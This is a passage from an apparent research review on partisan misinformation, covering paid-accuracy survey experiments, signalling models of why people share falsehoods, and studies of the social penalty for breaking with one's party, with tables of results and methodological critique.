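| Congenial, true | 68.1% | 65.8% |
| Uncongenial, true | 40.0% | 46.5% |
| Congenial, false | 52.1% | 41.8% |
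| Uncongenial, false | 26.2% | 25.2% |

Unlike the bonus in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, payment reduced acceptance of false claims that suited people's politics by about ten points. So some people who accept such claims either don't believe them or haven't thought much about them. But about two-thirds of the partisan gap remained.

The second experiment raised the stakes from 10 cents to $1.50, gained or lost on each message. Among its 402 participants, 78% of the gap remained, and errors cost them on average more than half of the bonus they could have earned. This is decent evidence that 10 cents wasn't simply too little. It doesn't show that larger payments work less well, because the two experiments recruited people from different websites.

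The participants might still have had no idea which messages were true and cheered for their party, as Bullock and colleagues' formula allows. In the third experiment, with 592 people, calling a message false neither earned nor lost money. In the strictest version, calling a true message true earned 50 cents and calling a false one true lost $1.50, so it was worth calling a message true only if it seemed more than 75% likely to be true. People who were only breaking ties in their party's favour should have called most of the messages false.

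The incentives again reduced the gap, by 25% to 44%, but more than half of it remained in every version. Stein and colleagues conclude that many partisans were confident in their errors. This argument assumes that people worked out the odds at least roughly, which some probably didn't. Still, the result is hard to explain if most partisans were only pretending.

People earned money for matching published research, which may be wrong or out of date. One "true" message said that the number of undocumented migrants was falling, but the trend had since changed. This is only a limited problem because Stein and colleagues measured how differently liberals and conservatives judged each message, and that difference doesn't depend on which messages were true.

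Their results show that people can sincerely hold group-congruent beliefs about claims they have never seen before. The results don't establish that group identity causes these beliefs, since differences in what people have read could produce the same gap between groups.

### Disagreement about the economy

Graham's review left open how much partisans exaggerate when they talk about the economy, one of the topics with the strongest evidence of expressive responding. When Trump returned to office in 2025, Democrats became much gloomier about the economy and Republicans much more cheerful. That April and May, Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government hadn't yet released, so nobody could look up the answers. Some could earn $2 for a correct prediction.

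*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports a partisan gap in economic views of 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, but the parties remained about as far apart. People also wrote down much the same reasons with and without the bonus. Graham thought the gap was mostly genuine, though he couldn't rule out a small amount of expressive responding.

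In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about inflation. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in September 2024, under Biden, and 1,017 in March 2025, under Trump. About half of the second group had also been in the first. Everyone forecast inflation for the coming year. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 if their forecast proved accurate.

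Rholes and Wabitsch in effect ranked the Democrats' and the Republicans' forecasts separately from lowest to highest, then took the average difference between forecasts at the same place in the two rankings. Payment reduced this gap from 8.6 to 2.2 percentage points before the election, and from 18.2 to 6.1 after it. They concluded that roughly 70% of the partisan gap was "cheap talk", meaning things people say because they lose nothing by saying them.

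But that measure gives a lot of weight to extreme forecasts. In March 2025, unpaid Democrats expected inflation of 14.9% on average, although the median Democrat expected only 5%. Payment narrowed the gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican by 38%, from 3.2 points to 2.0. So the payments mainly stopped people from giving extreme forecasts, and much of the ordinary disagreement between the parties remained.

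Careless typing alone doesn't explain the extreme forecasts, because the payments mainly moderated Republicans' forecasts before the election and Democrats' afterwards. People seem to exaggerate when they dislike the president. But Rholes and Wabitsch can't tell whether someone who forecast 40% inflation was lying to make a point ("cheap talk") or was so gloomy that the number seemed right to her at the time.

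Payment also changed how people seemed to learn. Between two rounds of forecasts, participants saw projections from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Among unpaid participants, Republicans gave these projections less weight than Democrats did, which looks like motivated reasoning. When participants could earn money for accuracy in both rounds, the two parties gave the projections about the same weight on average, because Democrats relied on them less than unpaid Democrats did. Some apparent motivated reasoning in unpaid surveys may therefore be people cheering for their party.

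The two studies took place within weeks of each other in 2025, so a change in the political mood probably doesn't explain why they differ. How the researchers scored the answers may explain part of it. Graham also scored answers only by whether people expected a figure to improve, worsen or stay the same, and scored this way, the bonus did not change the gap. A Democrat who cuts her inflation forecast from 30% to 5% still expects inflation to get worse. Payment can therefore remove most of the exaggeration while people still disagree about whether things will improve or worsen.

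Partisans' beliefs about growth may also be more sincere than their beliefs about inflation. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert studied professional forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey. According to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025), Republican forecasters predicted growth 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than Democratic forecasters when a Republican was president, and their forecasts were less accurate at those times. The researchers found no such bias in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Wake Forest University attributes the difference to growth being harder to forecast, which leaves more room for hope. Professionals are unlikely to skew their forecasts just to show support for their party in a survey. Graham asked about growth as well as inflation, while Rholes and Wabitsch paid only for forecasts of inflation.

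Some of the disagreement about inflation probably has a real basis too. When Binder, Couture and Smit asked consumers what came to mind when they thought about future inflation, the most common themes were tariffs and Trump. A Democrat who expected tariffs to raise prices had a reason for a high forecast, and paying for accuracy would not have changed it.

Both studies also asked about the national economy, where politics affects answers most. *Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding* compares daily survey answers and reports that people's assessments of their own finances are less politicised. This fits either theory of expressive responding, since a person's bank balance is little evidence about the president and she already knows roughly what it is.

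### Betting on a stolen election

Paying for correct answers is a poor test of belief when the two sides disagree about who can judge what is correct. Someone who thinks fraud decided the 2020 election, but expects the researchers to disagree, can earn the money by giving the answer they think the researchers want. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by letting people bet on events that Trump's supporters were predicting.

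In late November 2020, when Trump was still trying to overturn the election result, researchers asked 932 Republicans who would be president on 21 January. With no money at stake, 26.6% said Trump. Each person then chose a ticket for a $100 draw that would pay out only if the candidate on the ticket was president that day, and 20.9% chose Trump's. So about a fifth of the Republicans who predicted that Trump would stay in office may have said so to show support for him, not because they believed it.

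By July 2021 a rumour was spreading that new evidence of fraud would return Trump to office by the end of August. Graham and Yair randomly assigned people either to say whether this would happen or to bet on it in a $500 draw. Among Republicans, 14.9% of those who were only asked predicted his return, as did 14.5% of those who bet.

These bets are weaker evidence of sincerity than they appear. If each draw had one prize, a ticket was worth about ten cents, so a loyal Republican could bet on Trump to show support at almost no cost. Stakes that small can still matter, since ten-cent payments cut the partisan gap by more than half in one of Bullock and colleagues' experiments. About 8% of Democrats also bet on Trump's return, which suggests that some people in both parties weren't paying attention. The bets also tested predictions that follow from the stolen-election claim, not the claim itself.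 In the same July survey, 55% of Republicans agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud, far more than the share who expected Trump to return.

Graham and Yair tested belief in the fraud claim directly with other techniques, and none significantly reduced the number of Republicans who endorsed it. Requests for honesty had no clear effect, and neither did first asking people whether electing Biden had been a mistake, so that they could express their disappointment separately. A list experiment estimated that 52.7% of Republicans believed the claim, close to the 55% who said so when asked directly, but the estimate had a margin of error of about ten points either way.

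Most Republicans who endorsed the claim therefore probably thought it was true, but many weren't sure. Graham and Yair found that about half of those who endorsed it were confident, while the rest only thought it likely. The less confident half may be easier to persuade that the claim is false.

Garrett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people were cheering for their side by endorsing anything that made their rivals look bad. Over eight rounds of surveys during and after the 2020 election season, they asked the same people whether they had heard and believed falsehoods invented for the study. Some of these decoys made a person's own side look bad, and matching ones made the other side look bad. People who were cheering should say yes more often to decoys about their rivals, but reported exposure and belief tended to be similar for the two kinds.

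This is evidence against reflexive cheering, but it seems to conflict with Schwalbe and colleagues' results from the same election, in which Trump's supporters and opponents found invented headlines much more believable when the headlines suited their politics. Perhaps the decoys were less appealing than stories about Trump beating a chess grandmaster, or perhaps people will rate a story that suits their politics as plausible but won't claim to believe it. The two studies used different questions, so both results could be right.

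### Which answer is the real one?

If Kahan is right that payment gives people a motive they normally lack, the paid answers are the artificial ones. Bullock and colleagues' own data partly support him. People whose factual answers were more favourable to Democrats were more likely to plan to vote for Obama. A typical difference in answers was associated with a gap of 22 percentage points when people were not paid, but only 13 points when they were. If a good measure of belief is one that predicts what people do, the unpaid answers were the better measure.

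Bullock and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Someone whose support for Obama leads her to say that the economy did badly under Bush will also vote for Obama. Her answer then predicts her vote only because both come from her party loyalty, so we can't infer from it whether facts influenced her. This seems right as a point about measuring beliefs, but it doesn't show that insincere answers are harmless.

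In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman argue that Trump supporters who say the election was stolen without believing it will probably act on the loyalty that made them say it. They therefore dispute the idea that such cheering is "good news for democracy," which assumes that people who know the truth can act on it. Graham agrees that cheerleaders may act like believers but objects to counting them as believers for that reason. The distinction matters because a fact-check could help someone who sincerely believes the claim, but a cheerleader already knows the truth.

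Kahan's objection also suggests that these experiments may understate how often people outside surveys say things they don't believe to support their party. In an anonymous survey, people gain little from loyalty beyond the private satisfaction of supporting their party, and for many a few cents outweighed that. Among friends who care about the answer, someone may have much more to gain by repeating the party's claim, and nobody pays her to be accurate.

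## Does spreading a falsehood win standing in the group?

A member who repeats her party's claims among friends may gain their approval whether the claims are true or false. Some philosophers and economists go further and argue that a falsehood can win her more standing than a truth would. People on both sides will say that Paris is in France, so saying it doesn't show which side she is on. But if she says something that outsiders find absurd, they will think less of her, and her friends may take her willingness to accept that as proof that she is committed to the group.

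People seem to lose some goodwill when they don't pass on a falsehood that their friends are spreading. But on average, they expect more approval for sharing true stories than false ones, and on Twitter they seem to get more.

### Why an absurd claim might show loyalty

The stronger argument comes from signalling theory, which biologists use to explain features that look wasteful. The notes to *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, an interview with the philosopher on the podcast Hear This Idea, give the peacock's tail as an example. The tail is heavy, takes a lot of energy to grow and makes the bird easy for predators to spot. On one explanation, it impresses potential mates because only a strong and healthy bird could survive with such a burden.

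Another philosopher, Eric Funkhouser, applies the theory to beliefs. In *A tribal mind* (2020), he argues that people lean towards beliefs that their in-group welcomes, and that some of these beliefs, such as climate change denial and religious belief, work as signals. Other members notice the belief and treat the believer better for it. On the web page for his book project, *The Signaling Mind*, he describes them as "both genuine beliefs and literal signals". He also thinks such beliefs can harm the believer. His example in Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale* is someone whose doubts about Covid help her among like-minded friends but harm her when they lead her to refuse the vaccine.

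*The origin and function of arbitrary signals* (Wernerfelt, 2024) reports Williams's argument that people may embrace views that outsiders find ridiculous because accepting the ridicule shows commitment to the in-group. Like Funkhouser, Williams assumes they sincerely hold these views. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini does not make that assumption. On her account, the main point of sharing a fake story is sometimes to show which group one belongs to, and some people are especially inclined to share false claims that favour their side over true ones.

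Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby (2020), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood*, suggest that the motive has evolved roots. They see fake news and hostile political rumours as another example of people abandoning truth during a conflict. Salon's *A terrifying new theory* (2021) explains that for early humans, belonging to a successful group was as essential as food and water. If so, a person might enjoy passing on a nasty rumour about a rival group without working out what she would gain. This is hard to test, because she could also have learned to enjoy it from years of watching how her friends react. Funkhouser allows for either origin.

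*Showing our seams*, a reply to Funkhouser, accepts his basic case but argues that he leaves out mental states short of full belief and beliefs that people use as signals to themselves. His book project now includes signals to oneself. The point about partial belief seems important for political claims, since Graham and Yair found that about half of the Republicans who endorsed the stolen-election claim thought it only likely. Such people can show loyalty by endorsing the claim without lying or being sure it is true.

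### When the signal works

Wernerfelt, a management professor at MIT, turned the argument into a mathematical model. He compares saying that the 2020 election was stolen to men growing their hair long in the 1960s, or women smoking Virginia Slims, a cigarette marketed to them in the 1970s. All three declared support for a cause, admitted people to a circle of supporters and drew scorn from others. In his model, a person who makes such a claim gets:

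payoff = α + θ × β − γ

Here α is how much she likes expressing support for the cause, and is negative if she opposes it. β is the general value of belonging to the circle of supporters, θ is how much she in particular cares about belonging, and γ is the scorn she gets from everyone else. She makes the claim if the payoff is above zero.

In Wernerfelt's example, half the population supports the cause and half opposes it. Supporters have an α of 1 and a θ of 2, while opponents have an α of −1 and a θ of 1. The table adds made-up values for β and γ.

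| Situation | β | γ | Supporter's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate scorn | 2 | 2 | 1 + 4 − 2 = 3 | −1 + 2 − 2 = −1 | Supporters only |
| No scorn | 2 | 0 | 1 + 4 − 0 = 5 | −1 + 2 − 0 = 1 | Everyone |
| Severe scorn | 2 | 6 | 1 + 4 − 6 = −1 | −1 + 2 − 6 = −5 | Nobody |
| Very attractive circle | 4 | 2 | 1 + 8 − 2 = 7 | −1 + 4 − 2 = 1 | Everyone |

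The claim identifies supporters only when the scorn for it is moderate. If nobody minds the claim, as with an accepted truth, opponents who would enjoy the group's company make it too, so it no longer sets supporters apart. If the scorn is too severe, even supporters keep quiet. With β at 2, the signal works when γ is between 1 and 5. The signal can also fail when the group's company is very attractive, which is roughly what Wernerfelt thinks happened to long hair. By the 1970s it was fashionable, and many conservative men wore it.

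The model also requires that people disagree about whether the claim is true and that enough of them know what someone signals by making it. A false story that few people have heard of can't identify the people who repeat it as supporters of a group. Wernerfelt thinks election denial met both conditions, because a charismatic president proposed it and gave it enormous publicity.

People can sometimes avoid outsiders' scorn by making the claim only to friends. Wernerfelt argues that the claim can still signal commitment as long as the group can't tell who has hidden it from outsiders and not too many opponents take advantage of this. That seems reasonable, although a private message among friends must then be weaker proof of commitment than a public post.

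The model makes the argument precise, but Wernerfelt used no data, and anyone could choose the four values to fit almost any claim, as with Van Bavel and Pereira's formula. He suggests a test. If a claim is spreading because it works as a signal, the people who feel most strongly about the cause should adopt it first, and the average strength of feeling among those who make it should fall as it spreads.

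Sincere belief is a bigger problem for the election example. Graham and Yair's results suggest that most Republicans who endorsed the stolen-election claim probably thought it was true. A sincere believer may say so without thinking about how outsiders will see her. Wernerfelt replies that it doesn't matter whether the speaker believes the claim, as long as some other people think it false and look down on her for it. He may be right about how her friends interpret what she says, but the model then can't explain how she came to believe it.

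For a falsehood to earn a person extra credit for loyalty, her friends also have to recognise it as a claim that brings scorn. In Sisak and Denter's model (*Information Sharing with Social Image Concerns and the Spread of Fake News*, 2024), everyone can see a story's headline, but finding out whether the story is made up takes effort. If most of her friends look only at headlines, they can't tell whether she has shared a fabrication or an ordinary partisan story, so the fabrication earns her no extra credit.

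### What people lose by not joining in

The most direct evidence that groups reward falsehoods comes from Lawson, Anand and Kakkar (2023), in *Tribalism and tribulations*. They tracked 51,537 pairs of Twitter users over two periods. When one member of a pair shared a false story and the other did not, the two became less likely to interact over time. In a second field study, with a sample of 178,411, the link between sharing the same content and interacting more was stronger among people who spread fake news than in a random sample of Twitter users.

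Even a tiny drop in contact would show up in a sample of that size, so the result doesn't mean that people who stay silent lose many friends. An observational study also can't establish why contact fell. Two users might have become friends because both were angry about lockdowns. If one then lost interest, she would stop sharing lockdown stories, true or false, and have less to say to her friend, even if the friend never penalised her. Someone who was giving up Twitter would also share fewer stories and have less contact with friends.

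Lawson and colleagues ran five experiments to deal with this problem. *The Social Costs of Not Sharing Fake News*, Lawson's summary of the work in INSEAD Knowledge, describes one in which participants picked six false stories they would consider sharing, then evaluated hypothetical friends who had or hadn't shared the participants' posts. They were less keen to interact with the friends who hadn't. The experimenters decided which friends shared the stories, so fading interests can't explain the result.

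It could still come from a liking for similar people. Deschrijver and Ramsey found that participants gave more money to strangers whose coin flips matched their own, and sharing the same six stories is a much more meaningful similarity. On this reading, people drift away from a silent friend because she seems less like them, without thinking her disloyal.

Lawson and colleagues found that the social penalty for not sharing was higher for fake news than for other content, including news that was merely very partisan. This fits the signalling account better, since one might expect both kinds of story to matter equally if people only wanted similar friends. But false stories are also rarer, and two people who share a rare interest usually have more in common than two who share a popular one, so a preference for similar friends could also explain the finding. It is therefore decent evidence that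 false stories strengthen social ties, but weaker evidence that they do so because they are false.

The social penalty for not sharing a false story could be as high as the penalty for sharing something from the opposite ideological side. On Twitter, the penalty for not sharing was higher among conservatives than liberals, but the experiments didn't consistently reproduce that difference. In the fifth study, people who identified more strongly with their party expected a higher penalty for not sharing. Those who expected a higher penalty were more likely to share, even after Lawson and colleagues controlled for partisan identity and how accurate people thought the stories were. This is useful evidence for the social-identity account, since questionnaires about a general need to belong had shown little. Asking how a particular group would respond to a particular act may be a better way to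 measure belonging.

### What people gain by sharing the truth

Lawson and colleagues compared people who shared a false story with people who didn't, but the stronger argument is about how the approval people get for false stories compares with the approval they get for true ones. Ghezae, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth*, made that comparison in three surveys with 3,038 people and 588 headlines. Participants rated how much sharing each headline would improve their reputation in their social network, how accurate the headline was and how favourable it was to their party.

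| Survey | People | Link between expected gain and perceived accuracy | Link between expected gain and favourability to own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 1,319 | 0.694 | 0.702 |
| November 2021 | 853 | 0.665 | 0.347 |
| April 2022 | 866 | 0.821 | 0.354 |

The numbers are regression coefficients, and a larger one means that the expected gain rose more steeply with the rating. People expected to gain from sharing headlines that helped their party, as any version of the social-identity account predicts, but also from sharing headlines they thought accurate. Accuracy mattered slightly more for the most favourable headlines, though this difference disappeared once Ghezae and colleagues controlled for other features of the headlines, such as familiarity. Accuracy should have mattered less for those headlines if partisans didn't care whether a flattering story was true.

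People might call a headline accurate simply because they like it, so Ghezae and colleagues also used an outside standard, counting headlines as false if fact-checkers had rejected them and as true if they came from reputable mainstream outlets. Participants still expected sharing the true ones to win more standing, and the advantage was about the same however favourable the headline was. Similarly, they expected sharing true headlines to do more to make a person look like a strong and loyal partisan, which is a problem for the idea that falsehoods are especially good at showing loyalty.

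The results look less favourable to truth in two subgroups. Among strong partisans in the third survey, the advantage of objectively true headlines shrank as the headlines became more favourable to their party, though the first two surveys showed no such effect. Ghezae and colleagues also examined the 637 people, 21% of the sample, who said they were likely to share more than half of the false headlines they saw. These people expected about the same gain from objectively true headlines as from false ones, but more from headlines they themselves thought accurate. So they didn't expect any reward for spreading falsehoods as such, but they were also poor at recognising them.

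The researchers then looked at more than 26,000 tweets to see how much approval people received for sharing the same headlines. They measured approval in likes per retweet and left out tweets of headlines that favoured the other party, because many of those were probably criticism. Headlines that were true by the outside standard received slightly more approval than false ones, and the advantage was larger for headlines that favoured the user's party. When the researchers judged truth by participants' average accuracy ratings instead, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

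Other researchers had validated likes per retweet as a sign of approval, but it is an awkward measure here because a follower who approves of a false story may retweet it, which would lower its score. The tweets are therefore weaker evidence than the surveys.

The surveys are also limited because they asked about a person's whole social network, which might include her boss and sceptical brother as well as her political friends. In Wernerfelt's model, someone who spreads a falsehood loses standing with outsiders but gains it within her group, so an average over both could hide a gain among the people she most wants to impress. Most of the headlines were probably also too obscure to be emblems of a group. A fair test of the model would use well-known emblems such as the stolen-election claim. Given Ghezae and colleagues' results, Wernerfelt accepts that people probably prefer to say true things,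 but adds that they may still say some false ones.

Earlier experiments also suggest that sharing falsehoods damages a person's reputation. Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020), in *Why do so few people share fake news?*, found that people trusted a source less after it shared false news, even when the news suited their politics. A source lost more trust by sharing one false story among true ones than it gained by sharing one true story among false ones. Most participants said they would share a false story only if paid, and they were more likely to want payment when their reputation was at stake.

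### How both results can be right

Suppose a woman would gain 3 points of goodwill from her friends by sharing a true story that favours their party, and 2 by sharing a false one. Normally she loses nothing by staying silent. But this week all her friends are sharing the same false story about a rival politician, and she would lose 1 point because they would notice if she didn't join in.

Ghezae and colleagues in effect compared the true story with the false one and found that the true story was worth more, 3 against 2. Lawson and colleagues found that joining in with the false story was better than staying out of it, 2 against −1. Both findings are correct, because they rest on different comparisons. Her friends would think more highly of her if she found a true story just as damaging to the politician, but often there isn't one, or she doesn't have time to look for it.

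The studies also measured different kinds of standing. Altay and colleagues asked whether people would trust someone as a source of news, while Lawson and colleagues asked whether they would want to spend time with someone. People can enjoy a relative's company without believing the stories he forwards.

On this explanation, a group can push its members to spread falsehoods just by expecting them to share whatever is going round, some of which will be false. The group doesn't have to value falsehood. This claim is more modest than Williams's or Bergamaschi Ganapini's, and the evidence for it is better.

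### Like-minded audiences

If people share stories partly to please their friends, they should share different stories when different people are watching. Marie and Petersen (2025) first looked for this in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* among 1,308 American Twitter users, who had said in a survey whether they thought most of their followers were Democrats or Republicans. Their statistical model predicted the number of stories each user had shared from reliable outlets.

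| Followers | Congenial stories shared | Uncongenial stories shared |
|---|---|---|
| Least like-minded | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Most like-minded | 47.6 | 1.0 |

Users who thought their followers were on the other side did not favour news that suited their own side. Marie and Petersen acknowledge that this may be partly because people who post partisan stories attract like-minded followers.

The results for false news were unclear because they depended on which list of unreliable websites the researchers used. With one list, users whose followers were more like-minded shared more false news that agreed with their views, while with the other they seemed to share less, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. False news was so rare in the data that both results are weak evidence.

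An experiment with 1,735 Democrats and Republicans gave clearer results. Participants imagined belonging to a Facebook group for one of their hobbies whose members were either strongly Democratic or strongly Republican. They then said how likely they would be to share each of 24 political stories with the group.

| Type of congenial story | Increase in willingness to share with an in-group audience |
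|---|---|
| True, not hostile to the other party | 0.34 |
| True, hostile | 0.31 |
| False, not hostile | 0.25 |
| False, hostile | 0.27 |

The increases, measured in standard deviations relative to an out-group audience, are small to moderate. A like-minded audience raised the sharing of true stories at least as much as false ones, which fits Ghezae and colleagues' results. If falsehoods showed loyalty better than truths, the sharing of false stories should have risen most.

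The instructions probably inflated these effects. Participants read that the group's members could be mean to people who didn't share their values, praised people who agreed with them, and would certainly like anyone who posted what they wanted to hear. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people respond to the prospect of approval, but weak evidence that they normally expect it from a hobby group.

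Participants could have won approval from the other side by sharing stories that suited it, but they were no more willing to share those stories with an out-group audience than with their own side. So approval seems to make people more willing to say things they already like, but not things they dislike. In Wernerfelt's terms, α matters as well as β, and someone with a strongly negative α won't make the claim however much they would enjoy the company.

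In a third study, with 1,637 people, Marie and Petersen looked at why participants wanted to share stories. Participants were more inclined to share when they wanted a like-minded audience to like them and to act, and when they thought a story was accurate and fitted their moral convictions. This study was observational, and people may not know their own motives very well, but there is little sign that social motives replace the wish to be accurate.

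### Sharing to hurt the other side

Some people may spread falsehoods to damage their opponents, whether or not it wins them standing. *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) linked survey answers from more than 2,300 American Twitter users to what they had posted. People who reported hating their political opponents were the most likely to share fake news. There was also some support for the idea that people share it to disrupt society. Political knowledge and a habit of analytical thinking made little difference. This is consistent with Pennycook and Rand's finding that reflective people are better at spotting fake headlines, because a person can recognise a dubious story and still post it.

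People who were more hostile to the other party also tended to share more mainstream news that suited their own side. Partisans therefore appear to look for material that makes their opponents look bad, some of which is false. The finding is strong evidence against the idea that they look for falsehoods as such. Fake news was also a small part of what they shared. In Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, Osmundsen, Petersen and Bor report that only 3,269 of the 85,344 links to national news sites, about 4%, were to sites with a history of publishing fake news.

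Republicans shared more fake news than Democrats, but the researchers doubt that Republicans were more hostile or cared less about truth. They analysed more than 500,000 headlines from news sites' front pages and found that centrist and pro-Democratic outlets were more negative about Republican politicians than about Democratic ones. Mainstream pro-Republican outlets were about equally negative about both, and only the pro-Republican fake news sites were consistently harsher on Democrats. Republicans who wanted to share attacks on Democrats therefore had fewer mainstream sources than Democrats who wanted to attack Republicans. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers gathered the headlines between 2016 and 2019, and mainstream coverage may have been harsher on Republicans partly because of what Trump's presidency was like.

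The study can't separate hostility from the wish for standing as motives for sharing. Someone who hates Democrats probably has friends who hate them too, and will win their approval by posting a nasty story whether or not she wants that approval. Osmundsen and colleagues told PsyPost (2021), in *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter*, that they were reluctant to make strong causal claims from correlations, and that the results might not hold on other platforms or in less polarised countries.

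Some of the disagreement in this field matches the divisions between research teams. Petersen worked on the evolutionary argument, the hostility study and the audience study, all of which emphasise group conflict. Pennycook and Rand, who think people share falsehoods mostly through inattention, were among Ghezae's co-authors. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but when several papers agree, it is worth checking whether they share authors.

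### Sharing what one doubts

Bergamaschi Ganapini's version of the signalling argument, in which people make statements mainly to show group membership, implies that partisans will share claims they don't believe. Kang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Partisan attitudes and the motivation behind the spread of misleading information* and found no evidence that partisan attitudes widened the gap between what people believed and what they shared. Instead, partisan attitudes made people slower to correct their mistaken beliefs, and those beliefs led them to spread misleading information.

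Gawronski and colleagues' headline experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants deciding what to share showed about the same preference for their own party's headlines as those judging truth. If loyalty were making people share stories that suited their side but that they didn't believe, the sharing group's preference should have been larger.

Kang and colleagues' result is compatible with the theories of Funkhouser and Williams, in which people believe what they say, but it makes those theories harder to tell apart from simpler ones. A partisan who believes a false story and gets likes for sharing it behaves the same way whether she came to believe it because her friends would approve or because she read it in a newspaper she trusts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much approval a belief brings and see whether the belief changes. Rathje and colleagues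 came close to this when they paid people to predict what their own party would like, but the payment did not make the participants' judgments of what was true any more biased.

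## What does it cost a member to break with the group's view?

A member who rejects her group's view can lose approval. Other members may impose social sanctions, such as criticising or avoiding her. Being shut out hurts even when she doesn't rely on them for anything practical. She may also feel uneasy about seeming disloyal, even if nobody reacts.

American partisans think less of members who disagree with their party, but ordinary members usually expect a much worse reaction than they get. Politicians have more to lose, and several Republicans who contradicted Trump about the 2020 election lost their posts or their seats.

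### Conformity and exclusion in the laboratory

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant sat with six to eight actors posing as participants, most of whom answered before he did. On some rounds all the actors gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that the 123 real participants were wrong on 36.8% of those rounds. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern, who were wrong 33% of the time, or 25% when correct answers earned money. On political questions, such as whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, participants went along with the actors 38% of the time.

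Some participants may have conformed because they feared disapproval, but others may have thought that five people who agreed probably saw better than they did. Franzen and Mader cite an early experiment by Crutchfield in which 58% of people under group pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of people who answered alone. Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously, so it's hard to see how the others could have punished them for disagreeing. Franzen and Mader also found no convincing link between conformity and the need for social approval. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present such results, reports that about 68% of the answers in Asch's critical rounds were independent.

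In a 1951 experiment on how groups treat dissenters, Stanley Schachter placed three actors in student clubs that were discussing what to do with a juvenile delinquent. One actor agreed with the majority, one disagreed throughout, and one disagreed at first but let the others persuade him. Members argued a good deal with the persistent dissenter, and afterwards they ranked him as the person they least wanted to keep in the club. They liked the actor who changed his mind about as much as the one who had agreed all along.

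Psychologists measure how much exclusion hurts with Cyberball, an online game of catch. Participants think they are playing with other people, but a computer controls the other players. Excluded participants stop receiving the ball after two throws. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 of these studies, with 11,869 participants. On measures such as mood, self-esteem and sense of belonging, excluded players scored on average more than 1.4 standard deviations worse than included players. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen excluded player does worse than a randomly chosen included one about 84% of the time.

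That is a large effect for a few minutes of being ignored by strangers. But the players never disagree with one another, so the game doesn't measure how often dissent leads to exclusion.

### Expected and actual reactions

*Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) reports ten studies of this question with 4,535 American Democrats and Republicans. Some participants predicted how a fellow party member would treat them if they moved away from the party's position on an issue. Others said how they would treat a member who had done so.

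In the first main study, 500 people considered abortion, immigration or gun control, whichever was an issue on which they agreed with their party. Some imagined switching to the other party's position and predicted how much another member of their own party would exclude, ignore, reject, disrespect or criticise them, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Others rated how they would react to a member who switched. The predictions averaged 3.95, while the ratings of people's own reactions averaged 2.59. Democrats and Republicans overestimated the penalty by about the same amount.

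The later studies used slightly different lists of penalties on the same 1-to-7 scale, and the gap kept appearing.

| What had changed | People | Expected penalty | Reported penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined switching sides on a partisan issue | 500 | 3.95 | 2.59 |
| Slightly weaker agreement, after a chat with the other person | 278 | 3.14 | 2.02 |
| Weaker agreement after writing an essay for the other side | 494 | 3.61 | 2.74 |
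| A real change of mind in the past year | 620 | 3.61 | 2.36 |

The chat study is the most realistic test of how people behave. Two members of the same party talked online for five minutes. One was then falsely told that the other's agreement with the party had dropped by one point on a seven-point scale after a neutral video. The other predicted how their partner would react, and 79% of these predictors expected a harsher reaction than their partner reported. They also thought that 18.7% of partners would ask to do the next task with someone else, but only 7.9% did. Each partner could also divide a ten-cent bonus. Partners kept 5.2 cents on average, while predictors expected them to keep 5.7.

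Across all ten studies, expected penalties were on average 0.87 standard deviations higher than reported ones. If both sets of figures follow a bell curve, someone predicting a penalty would name a higher figure than someone reporting one about 73% of the time.

People may have understated their hostility to look tolerant. The bonus is a weak check on this, because being generous cost them a few cents at most. The choice of partner is better evidence, since participants who disliked their partner could leave without explaining why. The gap also remained in a supplementary study in which Spelman and colleagues asked for a third party's point of view, which should reduce the wish to look open-minded.

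Overestimating how strongly other members hold the party's view doesn't seem to fully explain why people expect too large a penalty for breaking with it. The supplement to *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* describes a test with 401 people, in which those making predictions were told roughly how strongly their partner agreed with the party on abortion. Most of them understood this information, but they still expected a penalty of 4.12, while partners reported 2.47. The supplement also lists departures from the researchers' registered plans. The largest were in the essay study, where they combined three samples and dropped a planned comparison after seeing the results. These changes probably don't matter much, since the other studies found a similar gap.

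### How much of the fear is justified?

These comparisons don't isolate the penalty for dissent, because people might reject a stranger slightly whatever she believed. Three experiments by Spelman and colleagues allow a rough estimate by comparing partisan issues with non-partisan ones. In the first, some people imagined changing their minds about guns or abortion, and others about trivial matters, such as whether weather alerts should include emojis. In the other two, everyone considered the same issues, online gambling and government surveillance with AI, but the researchers told some people that the parties were deeply split over them and others that they weren't.

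Subtracting the penalty on non-partisan issues from the penalty on partisan ones gives the extra penalty for breaking with the party.

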